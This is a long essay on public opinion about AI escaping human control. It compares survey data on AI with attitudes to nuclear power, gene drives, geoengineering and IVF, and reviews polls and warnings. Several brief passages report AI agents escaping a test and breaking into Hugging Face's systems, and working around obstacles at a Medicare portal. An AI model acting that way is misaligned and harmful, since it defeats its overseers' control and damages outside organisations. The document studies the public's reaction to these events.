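*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a German study, is the closest thing to a psychometric study of AI's possible futures. The researchers gave 1,100 adults, matched to the population on age, gender and other characteristics, a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI will do or be in ten years. Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. They also asked about harm to society but dropped the question because the answers were almost identical to those about personal risk.

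On average, participants thought it slightly more likely than not that AI "can no longer be controlled by humans" in ten years (+18.1). They rated this as very risky (+57.2), not useful (−23.8) and clearly negative (−45.8). It had the eighth-highest risk rating and the eighth-worst overall rating of the 71 statements. Misuse by criminals was rated worst for both risk (+68.4) and overall (−66.1). This matches the American polls, in which more people feared humans using AI than AI alone.

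*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares the same answers with those of 119 academic AI experts. The table shows the statements most relevant to self-learning machines.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likely: public | Likely: experts | Risky: public | Risky: experts | Overall: public | Overall: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
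| learns faster than humans | +60.5 | +42.0 | +34.6 | +8.6 | −3.6 | +16.0 |
| can optimise itself | +45.0 | +58.0 | +43.0 | +30.4 | −9.5 | +29.0 |
| can recreate itself | +21.2 | +12.0 | +51.8 | +60.0 | −33.9 | −30.7 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1 | −24.2 | +57.2 | +43.9 | −45.8 | −50.8 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | +42.3 | +30.7 | −43.4 | −80.8 |

Ordinary Germans were almost neutral about a machine that learns quickly, only mildly negative about one that improves itself, and far more negative about one that escapes control. The experiments with Corion and ShopWise could not separate learning from autonomy, but these ratings suggest that a machine's ability to learn does not by itself bother people.

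Experts thought humans were unlikely to lose control, and the public disagreed, but both groups rated the outcome about equally negatively. Only about 25 experts judged each statement, most of them in Germany, so their figures are rough. They also answered well before AI agents broke into outside organisations in 2026, and some may think differently now.

### Benefit counts for more than risk

Brauner and colleagues then calculated how perceived risk and benefit together predict the overall judgement of a statement. Benefit had a weight of 0.71 and risk a weight of −0.50. This means that a statement rated 10 points more useful than an equally risky one scored about 7 points better overall, while a statement rated 10 points riskier than an equally useful one scored about 5 points worse. Together the two ratings explained 96.4% of the differences in overall judgement between statements. How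 likely people thought a development was had no clear connection with how good or bad they found it.

This result counts against the view that fear drives opinion about AI, but it is weaker evidence than the 96.4% suggests, because "useful" and "positive" are close in meaning and people answered both questions about the same short sentence within seconds. The weights also vary between groups. When Brauner and colleagues compared people instead of statements, benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for the experts. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), benefit and risk counted about equally for 60 participants from China (0.48 and −0.46), while 52 from Germany gave benefit much more weight (0.72 and −0.34). Those were small convenience samples, so they are weak evidence about either country.

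The weights allow a rough test of whether people object to losing control beyond the risk they see in it. If they do, their overall judgement should be worse than their ratings of risk and benefit predict. For AI that humans can no longer control, the weights predict an overall judgement of about −45, and the actual figure was −45.8. For AI that destroys humanity, they predict about −42, and the actual figure was −43.4. Neither judgement is noticeably worse than predicted, whereas criminal misuse was judged at −66.1 against a prediction of about −53.

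Participants may have already counted permanence when they rated the risk, in which case this comparison would not show its effect. But they rated extinction, the most permanent outcome on the list, as less risky than losing control and less negative than misuse by criminals. They may have rated the risk lower because they thought extinction unlikely. That does not explain the less negative overall judgement, because Brauner and colleagues report that they told people to assume the development had come true when answering that question.

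Some participants probably did not take the statement literally. On average, participants rated AI that destroys humanity as less useless (−29.4) than AI that makes valuable works of art for sale (−37.6), which is very unlikely to be anyone's considered opinion. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick reactions rather than careful thought. These reactions matter in politics, but they are a poor guide to how people would weigh a permanent loss after thinking about it.

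When Brauner and colleagues asked participants to choose the most important aim for governing AI, 45.3% chose human control and supervision, followed by transparency at 13%. Only 4.5% chose accountability. This suggests that people want to keep the ability to correct AI. They may have favored control because it lets a person stop a machine before it does lasting harm, whereas accountability mostly matters afterwards, but the researchers did not ask for their reasons.

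None of the 71 statements specifies whether people could undo the change it describes. Even "can no longer be controlled" leaves open whether engineers might regain control later. The opinion polls have the same gap, which an experiment that varied only how reversible a harm is could fill. Researchers would have to treat a leaked model, an expensive dependence and a lost power to decide as separate cases, because someone who is unconcerned about the first may be horrified by the last.

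## The same fear about nuclear power, gene technology and climate engineering

Researchers have come closer to measuring how much permanence matters to people for other technologies than for AI, because the fear that inventions will escape their makers' control is much older than AI. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Winner (1977) treated this fear as a persistent theme of modern thought and tried to work out which parts of it were reasonable.

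One of Winner's examples involves no intelligent machine. On 1 August 1914 the German Kaiser ordered his army to mobilise, had second thoughts the same day, and asked his chief of staff, General Moltke, to stop the advance towards France. Moltke told him it could not be done. The timetable for just one of the forty army corps covered 6,010 railway cars. The historian Barbara Tuchman, whose account Winner retells, pointed to evidence that the army could have halted the plan. The Kaiser lost control because he knew how to start the system but not how to stop it, and because Moltke, who understood it, refused.

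Winner concluded that new technologies "are institutional structures" that settle how people live much as laws do, but without a vote. He thought the decision to use a technology at all usually mattered more than the rules for using it, and he did not claim that better regulators would solve the problem. He suggested preferring technologies that non-experts can understand, that are easy to change and that create little dependence, though he admitted this sounded utopian.

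Winner also quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who had argued that a programmer might set up an evolving system without understanding its limits, and so would not be fully responsible for what it did. Writing 27 years before Matthias described the responsibility gap, Winner asked what would stop such a program from becoming deadly.

### Nuclear power

A utility can close a nuclear plant but can't make its waste harmless. Half of the plutonium-239 in spent fuel is still there after about 24,000 years. A serious accident can also spread radioactive material over land that people then have to leave, as they did around Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986.

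In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of the spent fuel permanently. This is an unusually direct response to irreversibility, because it requires a plan for dealing with the waste before a plant can be built. The United States still has no permanent store for spent fuel from its power plants.

American support for cutting back nuclear power rose after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but fell in between. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania leaked a small amount of radiation and killed nobody. Gallup found that the share of Americans who wanted nuclear operations cut back until stricter rules were in place rose from 40% in 1976 to 66% after the accident. It had fallen to 55% by 1980, and was 66% again after Chernobyl.

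Answers to other questions showed less alarm. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* reports that after Three Mile Island 42% of Americans were less inclined to support nuclear power, and the same share said the accident had not changed their opinion. Only 23% wanted all plants closed. Opposition had also been growing before the accident. According to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a poll in October 1978 found 56% against a nuclear plant in their own community and 35% in favour, and the figures hardly changed when pollsters repeated the question after the accident. The article's abstract, which covers more than 40 polls, concludes that public support "did not erode".

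Specialists disagree even more about how Chernobyl affected public opinion. An article in the American Physical Society's newsletter, Physics and Society (2001), argues that Americans became ambivalent about nuclear power after Three Mile Island and that Chernobyl turned most of them firmly against it. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* cites the sociologist Eugene Rosa, who analysed 26 years of polls and found that Chernobyl made little difference. He found that opposition to new plants grew strongly in the early 1980s, alongside the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe.

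The polls conflict partly because they asked different questions, and a person can want existing plants to keep running but oppose new ones. After Chernobyl, 62% of Americans opposed building more plants. Yet the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* reports that 55% supported the use of nuclear energy in 1989, only three years after the accident. Support fell to 45% by 1999, while opposition stayed at about one in three and the share who didn't know doubled.

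Rosa's explanation is hard to prove, because two trends can rise together without one causing the other. But the accidents alone cannot account for the changes. The Three Mile Island accident also had different effects in different countries. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* describes large increases in opposition in Canada and Sweden, very little change in Japan and West Germany, and perhaps a decrease in France, although 76% of the French considered the accident serious or worse.

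### Modified bacteria and modified crops

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put such material into bacteria, often relatives of those that live in the human gut. They worried that a modified bacterium might escape from a laboratory, infect people and multiply, after which nobody could have collected it again.

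In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some genetic engineering experiments, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer viruses. The pause was voluntary, and researchers largely kept to it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated danger. These included physical barriers, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as using weakened bacteria that would die out if they escaped.

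The public had little part in this until 1976, when Harvard University planned a new laboratory for such work. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, objected, and the city council held crowded public hearings. The council asked the universities to suspend the riskier experiments and appointed a board of local residents to study them. The residents questioned scientists on both sides for months. In early 1977 they recommended that the research go ahead with some safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the council made their recommendation law. No epidemic followed, the federal government relaxed its rules over the next few years, and Cambridge became one of the world's centres of biotechnology.

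The people of Cambridge got a delay, a hearing and a say in the conditions, which they had lacked when the scientists made the decisions at Asilomar. They had not demanded a guarantee that nothing could go wrong.

Genetically modified crops, which grew out of the same science, met much more lasting resistance in Europe. Farmers plant them in open fields, where pollen and seed can spread, and shoppers may eat them without knowing. Claire Marris and other researchers held focus groups about them in several European countries around 2000. Participants asked why anyone needed these crops, who would profit, and who would answer for harm that appeared years later. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) cites this work as evidence that people who called the crops "unnatural" were expressing a broader unease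 about unintended long-term effects and about scientists' ambition to control nature.

The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. It then required labels and monitoring, and limited each approval to ten years unless it was renewed. The time limit lets a government reconsider its decision, although it does not bring back pollen that has already spread.

### Genes that spread by themselves

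A gene drive is a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population. Normally an animal passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and they pass it on in the same way.

A gene drive can spread through a population in a few generations. Suppose one insect in ten carries the drive, insects mate at random, every carrier passes the drive on, and it does them no harm. Only offspring with two unmodified parents lack the drive. They make up 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the next generation, so 19% carry it. The share of carriers then rises to 34%, 57%, 81% and 97% over the following four generations. An ordinary gene that gave the insects no advantage would stay about as rare as it began. In theory, a few releases could change a species wherever it lives, and scientists could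 not recall the insects.

Some gene drives are self-limiting, meaning their designers intend them to die out after a while or stay in one area. Jones, Delborne and colleagues (2019), in *Does the U.S. public support using gene drives in agriculture?*, surveyed 1,018 American adults to find out how much this matters to them. According to The Wildlife Society, 85% had never heard of gene drives, so the researchers first explained the possible risks and benefits and two uses that scientists had already studied. Jones and Mitchell (2019), in *Gene Drives in Wisconsin Agriculture*, give two examples of insects farmers would like to control: a fruit fly that lays its eggs in ripening berries and an insect that spreads a disease of citrus trees.

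The researchers compared support for gene drives that differed in three ways, and NC State's *Public Support for Gene Drives in Agriculture Tied to Limits* gives the results in percentage points.

| Feature of the gene drive | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Its spread can be limited, rather than unlimited | +22 | −19 |
| It targets a non-native species, rather than a native one | +12 | −9 |
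| It changes the insects but leaves them in place, rather than reducing their numbers | +2 | −2 |

Whether people could limit the gene drive mattered to participants nearly twice as much as whether the insect was native, and about ten times as much as whether the population would survive. Surprisingly, they hardly distinguished between eliminating a population of insects and altering it, though eliminating it sounds more drastic.

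Jones and Mitchell put support for self-limiting drives at 57 to 60%. At the other extreme, nearly half of the participants opposed an uncontrolled drive that would eliminate a native species, and another quarter neither supported nor opposed it, which leaves about a quarter in favour. The table fits these figures well. If the three effects add up, they lower support by 36 points, to between 21 and 24%.

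Even people who seek out food without genetically modified ingredients, about a fifth of the sample, were more likely to support than to oppose a limited gene drive against a non-native insect. But participants had to rely on the researchers' assurance that a drive would stay limited, and Zachary Brown, one of the researchers, said that such control is difficult to design. More than 62% trusted American universities and the Department of Agriculture to study gene drives, and participants trusted private companies least.

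The survey took place before anyone had decided to release a gene drive for farming. In 2018, the countries in the United Nations biodiversity treaty had called for caution and a case-by-case assessment before any release.

### Reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth

Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The particles would fall out within a year or two, so in one sense this is among the most reversible technologies discussed here. But Pidgeon and colleagues explain that if greenhouse gases had kept building up, stopping would cause a rapid rise in temperature. People might therefore have to keep spraying for generations. The hospital has the same problem with its scheduling system, which it can switch off in a minute but not without serious disruption.

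In 2011 a British project called SPICE planned to test some of the equipment. The full system would pump particles through a 20-kilometre pipe held up by a giant balloon. The test would use a pipe one kilometre long and spray only fresh water. Pidgeon and colleagues invited 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham to spend a day and a half discussing the plan. The participants heard from experts, described what they had learned to a friend or relative, and questioned a member of the SPICE team.

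Nearly all of them would have allowed the test, provided it was safe and the researchers were open about it. Very few were comfortable with actually using the particles. They asked how people would control or reverse such a scheme, who would take responsibility, and whether countries that had failed to agree on cutting emissions would ever agree on this. A British public dialogue in 2010 had already named controllability and reversibility among the main criteria for judging such research.

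Macnaghten and Szerszynski, in *Living the Global Social Experiment* (2013), describe a more sceptical public. They held seven three-hour discussions in Durham, Newcastle and London with eight people each, including groups of engineers, gardeners, outdoor workers and mothers of young children. Some participants, especially among the engineers, began by accepting the idea as a way to buy time. As they talked, it became clear that their acceptance depended on five conditions:

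- climate science is a reliable guide to policy
- research can predict the side effects
- research can show that the method works
- governments can manage it and will use it only against climate change
- democracy can cope with it

By the end, most participants thought it implausible that these conditions would be met. Several said that nobody could really test the method without using it on the whole planet. "We're the lab rats," one of the mothers remarked. Others said that it could work only under a "benign dictatorship", because no town or country could opt out of a changed climate. The last two conditions are political, and they support Winner's view that people worry about institutions as well as machines.

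The two studies differ partly because of how the researchers ran them. Macnaghten and Szerszynski left out technical experts, since people tend to defer to them, and told participants about earlier attempts to use weather control for military purposes. Pidgeon and colleagues included a member of the project. Macnaghten and Szerszynski acknowledge that some readers may think their choices shaped the answers, but argue that these choices were necessary to open up the debate. The two studies involved only 88 people, all in Britain, and are better evidence of how people reason about the subject than of how many hold each view. Macnaghten and Szerszynski do cite survey evidence that people become more sceptical of the method as they learn more about it.

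The SPICE team cancelled the test in June 2012, mainly because of difficulties over a patent application. In 2021 Harvard researchers called off a balloon test flight in northern Sweden after protests by environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. Neither test would have affected the climate, but opponents objected to what the tests might lead to. In an open letter, environmental groups had called SPICE a step towards a "very high-risk technological path".

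### Does the promise of control reduce opposition?

The gene-drive survey gives the clearest evidence that people object less to a technology if they can contain it. Older Pew surveys, reported in Scientific American's *What Worries People about Future Science and Tech Innovations?*, also support this. For a brain chip that improves thinking, 32% of Americans said they would find it more acceptable if its effects could be turned on and off, 16% said less acceptable, and 49% said it made no difference. For driverless cars, 87% favoured requiring a person who could take over.

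The brain-chip result is weaker than it looks. Twice as many people moved towards acceptance as away from it, but half did not change their view. Some may have objected to the chip for reasons an off switch would not address, such as unfairness to people without a chip. Participants also had to predict their own reactions, which people often do badly.

Reversibility also matters to specialists. *Perceptions and recommendations by scientists for a potential release* (2014) surveyed scientists in Nigeria about genetically modified mosquitoes. Most were sceptical, but most would encourage using the mosquitoes if there were evidence that people could remove them if a hazard appeared.

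Nearly all participants accepted the SPICE test, while almost none accepted the full scheme. This difference is less useful as evidence because the test was small, cheap and harmless as well as easy to stop, and participants may have accepted it for any of these reasons.

Some evidence suggests that containment is not people's main concern. *When is genetic modification socially acceptable?* (2017) asked 964 Americans about several uses of genetic modification. Only 44% accepted it in farm animals, but 75% supported modified mosquitoes against the Zika virus. Farm animals are much easier to recapture than mosquitoes, so people concerned mainly with containment should have been more willing to accept the farm animals. The obvious explanation is the benefit to health. Respondents were also more willing to accept genetic modification for medicine (62%) and human health in general (68%) than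 for grain (49%).

The way researchers describe a technology matters too. *Public attitudes to genetic technology for invasive pest control* (2025) found that 59% of participants supported using gene editing against invasive animals, with an average score of 3.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. An American study of a similar idea found an average of 3.88 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly below the middle. The two studies described the technology differently, which makes a precise comparison impossible, according to the 2025 study.

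A promise of containment therefore seems to lower opposition by a useful amount when people believe it. A survey researcher can state that a gene drive will stay in one valley, but a company or government has to convince people of this, which can be hard, judging by the British discussion groups. Participants who accepted the idea of reflecting sunlight did so reluctantly and on conditions, and those who examined the conditions most closely came to doubt that anyone would meet them.

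### Why people stopped fearing test-tube babies

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) joins an egg and sperm in a laboratory and places the embryo in a woman's womb. Before the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978, critics warned that the method might produce children with severe disabilities and would lead to the manufacture of human beings. Such disabilities would have been permanent. Some doctors and philosophers wanted the work stopped.

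Louise Brown was healthy, and millions of children have since been born through IVF. In the early 1990s Britain followed a government committee's recommendation and set up an authority to license clinics and embryo research. It also banned growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. IVF is now an ordinary treatment in much of the world, although some religious groups still oppose it.

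People came to accept IVF, but they do not get used to everything. Scientific American points out that resistance to cloning has persisted. IVF had several advantages. The most frightening possibility was that the children would be unhealthy, but doctors could check by examining them, and the results were mostly reassuring. The treatment helped couples with whom everyone could sympathise, and those who disapproved did not have to take part. Each treatment was also a separate decision, so a bad result in one clinic would not have spread to the next.

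These reasons are plausible but unproven, because nobody can test what would have happened without the licensing authority or the healthy babies. They do fit the other cases. Laboratory work with recombinant DNA also became ordinary after years without a disaster, under visible rules. Genetically modified crops gave European shoppers no obvious benefit and were hard to avoid without labels. Nuclear power gave everyone a small benefit through the electricity supply, but it had accidents, and its waste remained in place.

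### How AI compares

The table compares AI with the older technologies. The last column gives a prominent demand made about each technology. For AI, this is the aim Germans chose most often when researchers asked them about governing it.

| Technology | Can people recall it? | Does it spread by itself? | Who controls it? | Rule demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Plants can close, but waste and contamination remain | No, though fallout drifts | Utilities and governments | Stricter safety rules and a permanent store for waste |
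| Modified bacteria in laboratories | Yes, unless they escape and survive | Only after an escape | Research institutions | A pause, then containment |
| Modified crops | Partly | To some extent, through pollen and seed | Seed companies and farmers | Labels, monitoring and approvals that expire |
| Gene drives | Hardly, if their spread is unlimited | Yes, by design | Nobody, after an unlimited release | Limits on spread |
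| Reflecting sunlight | The particles fall out, but stopping may be dangerous | No | Whichever governments deploy it | International agreement |
| IVF | Clinics can stop offering it | No | Clinics and patients | Licences and a limit on embryo research |
| Self-learning AI | Yes on the developer's computers, no once others have copied it | Mostly through people who copy it | Mainly a few companies | Human control and supervision |

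Different situations involving AI resemble different technologies on this list. A model on its developer's own computers is somewhat like a reactor, because an identifiable company runs it and can shut it down. Published weights are more like an unlimited gene drive, although people have to copy them. A society that cannot manage without AI would be like a world that cannot safely stop spraying particles. A rule borrowed from one of these technologies may therefore not work for the other situations. Reactor-style licensing, for example, would do little to control weights already copied onto a million hard drives.

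AI also differs from all of them in that hundreds of millions of people already use it themselves, so their views rest partly on experience. Most participants in the gene-drive survey, by contrast, formed their opinions within minutes of first reading about the subject. Experience with AI could make the fear fade, as it did with IVF, and people who use AI do tend to worry less about it. But IVF births directly addressed what people had feared about IVF, whereas people learn little about whether later systems might escape control from using a chatbot every day.

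The benefits of AI are also unusually personal. Someone who gives up AI may lose an assistant, a tutor or an advantage at work, while someone who opposes a gene drive gives up slightly cheaper fruit. In the German study of possible AI futures, perceived benefit mattered more than perceived risk. People may therefore tolerate more uncertainty from AI than Europeans would accept from modified maize. The same benefits make AI harder to withdraw. Unlike an IVF patient, an AI user can also affect people who never agreed to take part, such as a colleague who loses her job.

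The last difference is that people speak of AI as having aims. In the British discussions of sunlight reflection, some participants pictured nature as a wild beast that would fight back, so the opponent they imagined was nature rather than the technology. A damaged reactor can release radiation and a gene drive can spread, but neither has a goal. Whether an AI model wants anything is disputed, but training can produce a system that pursues a goal and works around obstacles, as OpenAI's agent did at the Medicare portal. Engineers can build a containment vessel to withstand a known pressure, but it is much harder to contain a system that may search for weak points, and harder still to persuade a worried public that the containment will hold.

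## What warnings, news and incidents do to the fear

Very few people have watched an AI agent break into a computer network. Most hear about such incidents from reporters, politicians and friends, who choose what to pass on. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), the geographer Roger Kasperson and his colleagues tried to explain why an accident that experts consider minor can alarm a whole country.

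In the chain of steps that Kasperson and colleagues described, people first read an event as a signal of what else may happen. Slovic had explained this a year earlier with the example of a train crash, which can kill many people without causing much wider concern because people understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system, such as a nuclear reactor, may seem a sign of a catastrophe to come. Scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and neighbours then pass the signal on. Kasperson and colleagues called them "amplification stations", because each can make the signal louder by repeating it, dramatising it or arguing about it. Finally, people protest, avoid a product or demand rules. These reactions can cost far more than the accident did, and they can affect companies that had nothing to do with it.

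The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal fits this description well, because the political response went far beyond the known damage.

People can also weaken a warning's effect by dismissing it. The Pulse of NH reports that President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Some of his supporters presumably worry less as a result.

The word "amplification" suggests there is a correct level of fear. After Three Mile Island, engineers could measure the leaked radiation and compare it with the public's alarm, but nobody can measure the probability that people will lose control of AI. The theory can therefore help explain how the fear spreads, but it can't show whether people are too frightened.

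### An experiment with human-like wording and with warnings

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, by Betty Li Hou and colleagues, tested whether the style and the content of articles about AI can frighten people. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants answered questions about AI, read excerpts from three published articles, and then answered more questions. The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right, which left 815 people.

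Four of the five groups read neutral explanations of either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Half of these explanations described the systems in human-like terms. One stated that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version had "the mechanisms behind them".

The researchers judged the results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the data are five times as likely if the wording has no effect as if it has one. With the two technologies combined, the Bayes factors favoured little or no effect for 12 of 13 outcomes, including the fear of losing control. The result was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will equal human teachers. For language models alone, the result on losing control was also inconclusive.

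This makes it less likely that human-like wording explains why an autonomous Corion seemed more dangerous than one that could not turn itself on. Reading such wording every day for years could still have an effect.

The fifth group, of 97 people, read warnings about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37). These figures measure the strength of the evidence that answers changed, not the size of the change. The warnings had little or no effect on how people ranked users' and developers' responsibility for harm, or on their overall expectations about AI replacing workers.

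The result for fear of losing control was inconclusive. This is surprising because one of the statements on this subject, that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems, is close to what the warnings were about. But the group was small (97 people), and the researchers used different statements before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect.

The questions about safety testing also differed before and after, and everyone got them in the same order, so some of the apparent loss of confidence may come from the questions. The result on society is more reliable because it comes from a single question. But the researchers compared these 97 people's answers only with their own earlier ones, and someone who has just read several pages of warnings can easily guess which answer the researchers expect.

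### Do warnings of extinction hide present harms?

Some critics worry that extinction warnings distract people from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to the university's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. They published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025.

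Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present dangers or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised fear of catastrophe without reducing concern about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs, which suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. Participants remained much more concerned about the present problems than about catastrophe.

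These results come from more than 10,000 participants, so they are much better evidence that warnings can increase fear of catastrophe than the answers of 97 people. They also suggest that this fear adds to other worries instead of replacing them, which fits polls in which people call most of the listed dangers serious.

Extinction warnings could still distract newspapers and parliaments from other AI harms, a possibility the experiments did not test. Participants in an online experiment can worry about two things at once, but a newspaper has only one front page and a parliament has limited time. If a committee spends a whole afternoon on extinction, its members may not get to biased loan decisions, however much voters care about both.

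### The break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings after it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Neither company knew about it at first, according to The Straits Times. Hugging Face disclosed the attack in mid-July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents a few days later.

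More warnings came in September. A researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared AI might be on a path to wiping out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of this within the next decade at more than 10%. Leaders of large AI companies called for slower development and more oversight.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. Most of them had lost nothing in the break-in, but it should have been a strong signal because it involved an unfamiliar machine and suggested that worse might follow. If such signals drive the fear, autumn polls should show more of it than polls from before July.

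### Concern before July 2026

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) is a good baseline because Pew finished interviewing on 28 June, about two weeks before the break-in. It found that 52% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share was also 52% in the summer of 2023, then 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. The only large change in the series was the rise from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, to 52% the following summer.

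Other pollsters found that views of AI had become more negative before the break-in. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and by March 2026 this had risen to 55%. Over the same period, the share expecting more good than harm fell by 4 points and the share with no opinion fell by 7, so many people seem to have made up their minds, mostly against AI. YouGov also found that the share who expected AI to affect society badly rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in its next survey.

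The flat Pew series and the rising Quinnipiac series can both be right. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 can become much more pessimistic without changing her answer to Pew. Quinnipiac asked people to predict harm or good, with no option in between, rather than to compare two feelings.

Concern about extinction seems to have fallen after 2023. In April of that year, 46% of 20,810 adults surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI will "cause the end of the ...". In November the figure was 43% (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that it was 36% by the end of 2024, in a survey of 1,110 adults. The fear may have faded as the first excitement about ChatGPT passed, much as support for cutting back nuclear power fell in the years after Three Mile Island.

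### What changed after July

Answers to the poll question closest to loss of control hardly changed. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that in early October 2026, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. That was roughly the same share as in August 2025, almost a year before the break-in. The table lists this and other questions that pollsters asked more than once.

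| Question | Before the break-in | After the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (Reuters, voters) | roughly 62% (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (The Straits Times) | below 39% (March 2026) | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |
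| The government should not use AI to choose military targets (Reuters, voters) | 49% (August 2025) | 57% (October 2026) |
| I am angry about AI (Rutgers University) | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) |

The first two rows are evidence against a large effect from the summer's news. The two Reuters/Ipsos polls behind the first row each had a margin of error of about 2 points. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that the earlier poll sampled 4,446 adults, and the later one included 3,526 registered voters. The difference between two such polls has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a rise of 5 or 10 points would very likely have shown up.

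The small rise in the third row between August and September is within the margin of error. The increases in the last two rows are clear but hard to date. Anger about AI could have grown at any time in almost two years. Opposition to AI choosing military targets rose by 8 points over 14 months, and people had other reasons to think about the subject then. In March 2026, pollsters were already asking Americans about limits on the military's use of AI, YouGov reported.

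Some evidence suggests that concern rose faster in the autumn. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a survey from 18 to 21 September, just after the warnings from Anthropic's staff. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of such warnings. In the same month, some Britons told an Opinium poll that warnings had led them to use AI less. Concern may have risen in September even if the general expectation of harm did not, since Quinnipiac's question is about daily life, and a person can fear for humanity without expecting harm in their own daily life.

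False trends are easy to find in these polls. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* reports that 73% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos in June 2026 that they were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023. The September poll's figure was also 73%, but it came from a different question, so the two figures do not show that worry stayed level.

Comparing results from different pollsters can also mislead when the questions are almost the same. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, while the AP-NORC poll in September put it at 64%. Americans are unlikely to have become more relaxed about the pace of AI during a summer of hacking incidents. In both polls, 27% called the pace about right. The polls differed mostly in the share who called it too slow, which was 2% in the YouGov poll and 8% in the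 AP-NORC poll. This difference may come from how the pollsters recruited people.

### Liberals and conservatives

A steady overall figure can hide different trends among groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest survey. Among conservatives, the share hardly changed, from 45% to 44%.

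In 2023 the political right was, if anything, more worried than the left. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* reports that in May of that year 70% of Donald Trump voters and 60% of Joe Biden voters agreed that AI could threaten humankind. In the ABC poll of October 2026, however, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction.

Both sides heard about the same break-in, but Kasperson and colleagues would expect them to react differently, because people receive a signal through politicians and groups they trust. A Republican who hears from his president that the warnings are a hoax and a Democrat who hears that the president is protecting technology companies will draw different conclusions from the same news report. But YouGov's two figures can't show when the change happened, and liberals may have become more worried as soon as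 Trump took office in January 2025, well before any agent broke into Hugging Face.

### Why the polls cannot isolate a cause

Unlike Hou and colleagues, who decided which people read the warnings, pollsters could not control which Americans heard about Hugging Face, so they have no comparable group that missed the news. People who paid no attention to it probably differ from the rest in other ways, such as their interest in politics.

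A lot else happened between the surveys. Reuters' June poll followed a wave of job cuts that employers linked to AI, including the software company Intuit's plan to lay off 17% of its staff. Local fights over data centres had become an issue in the November elections. If concern rose in September, any of these could have contributed, and so could the resignation at Anthropic. The polls cannot separate the effect of the resignation from that of the break-in two months earlier.

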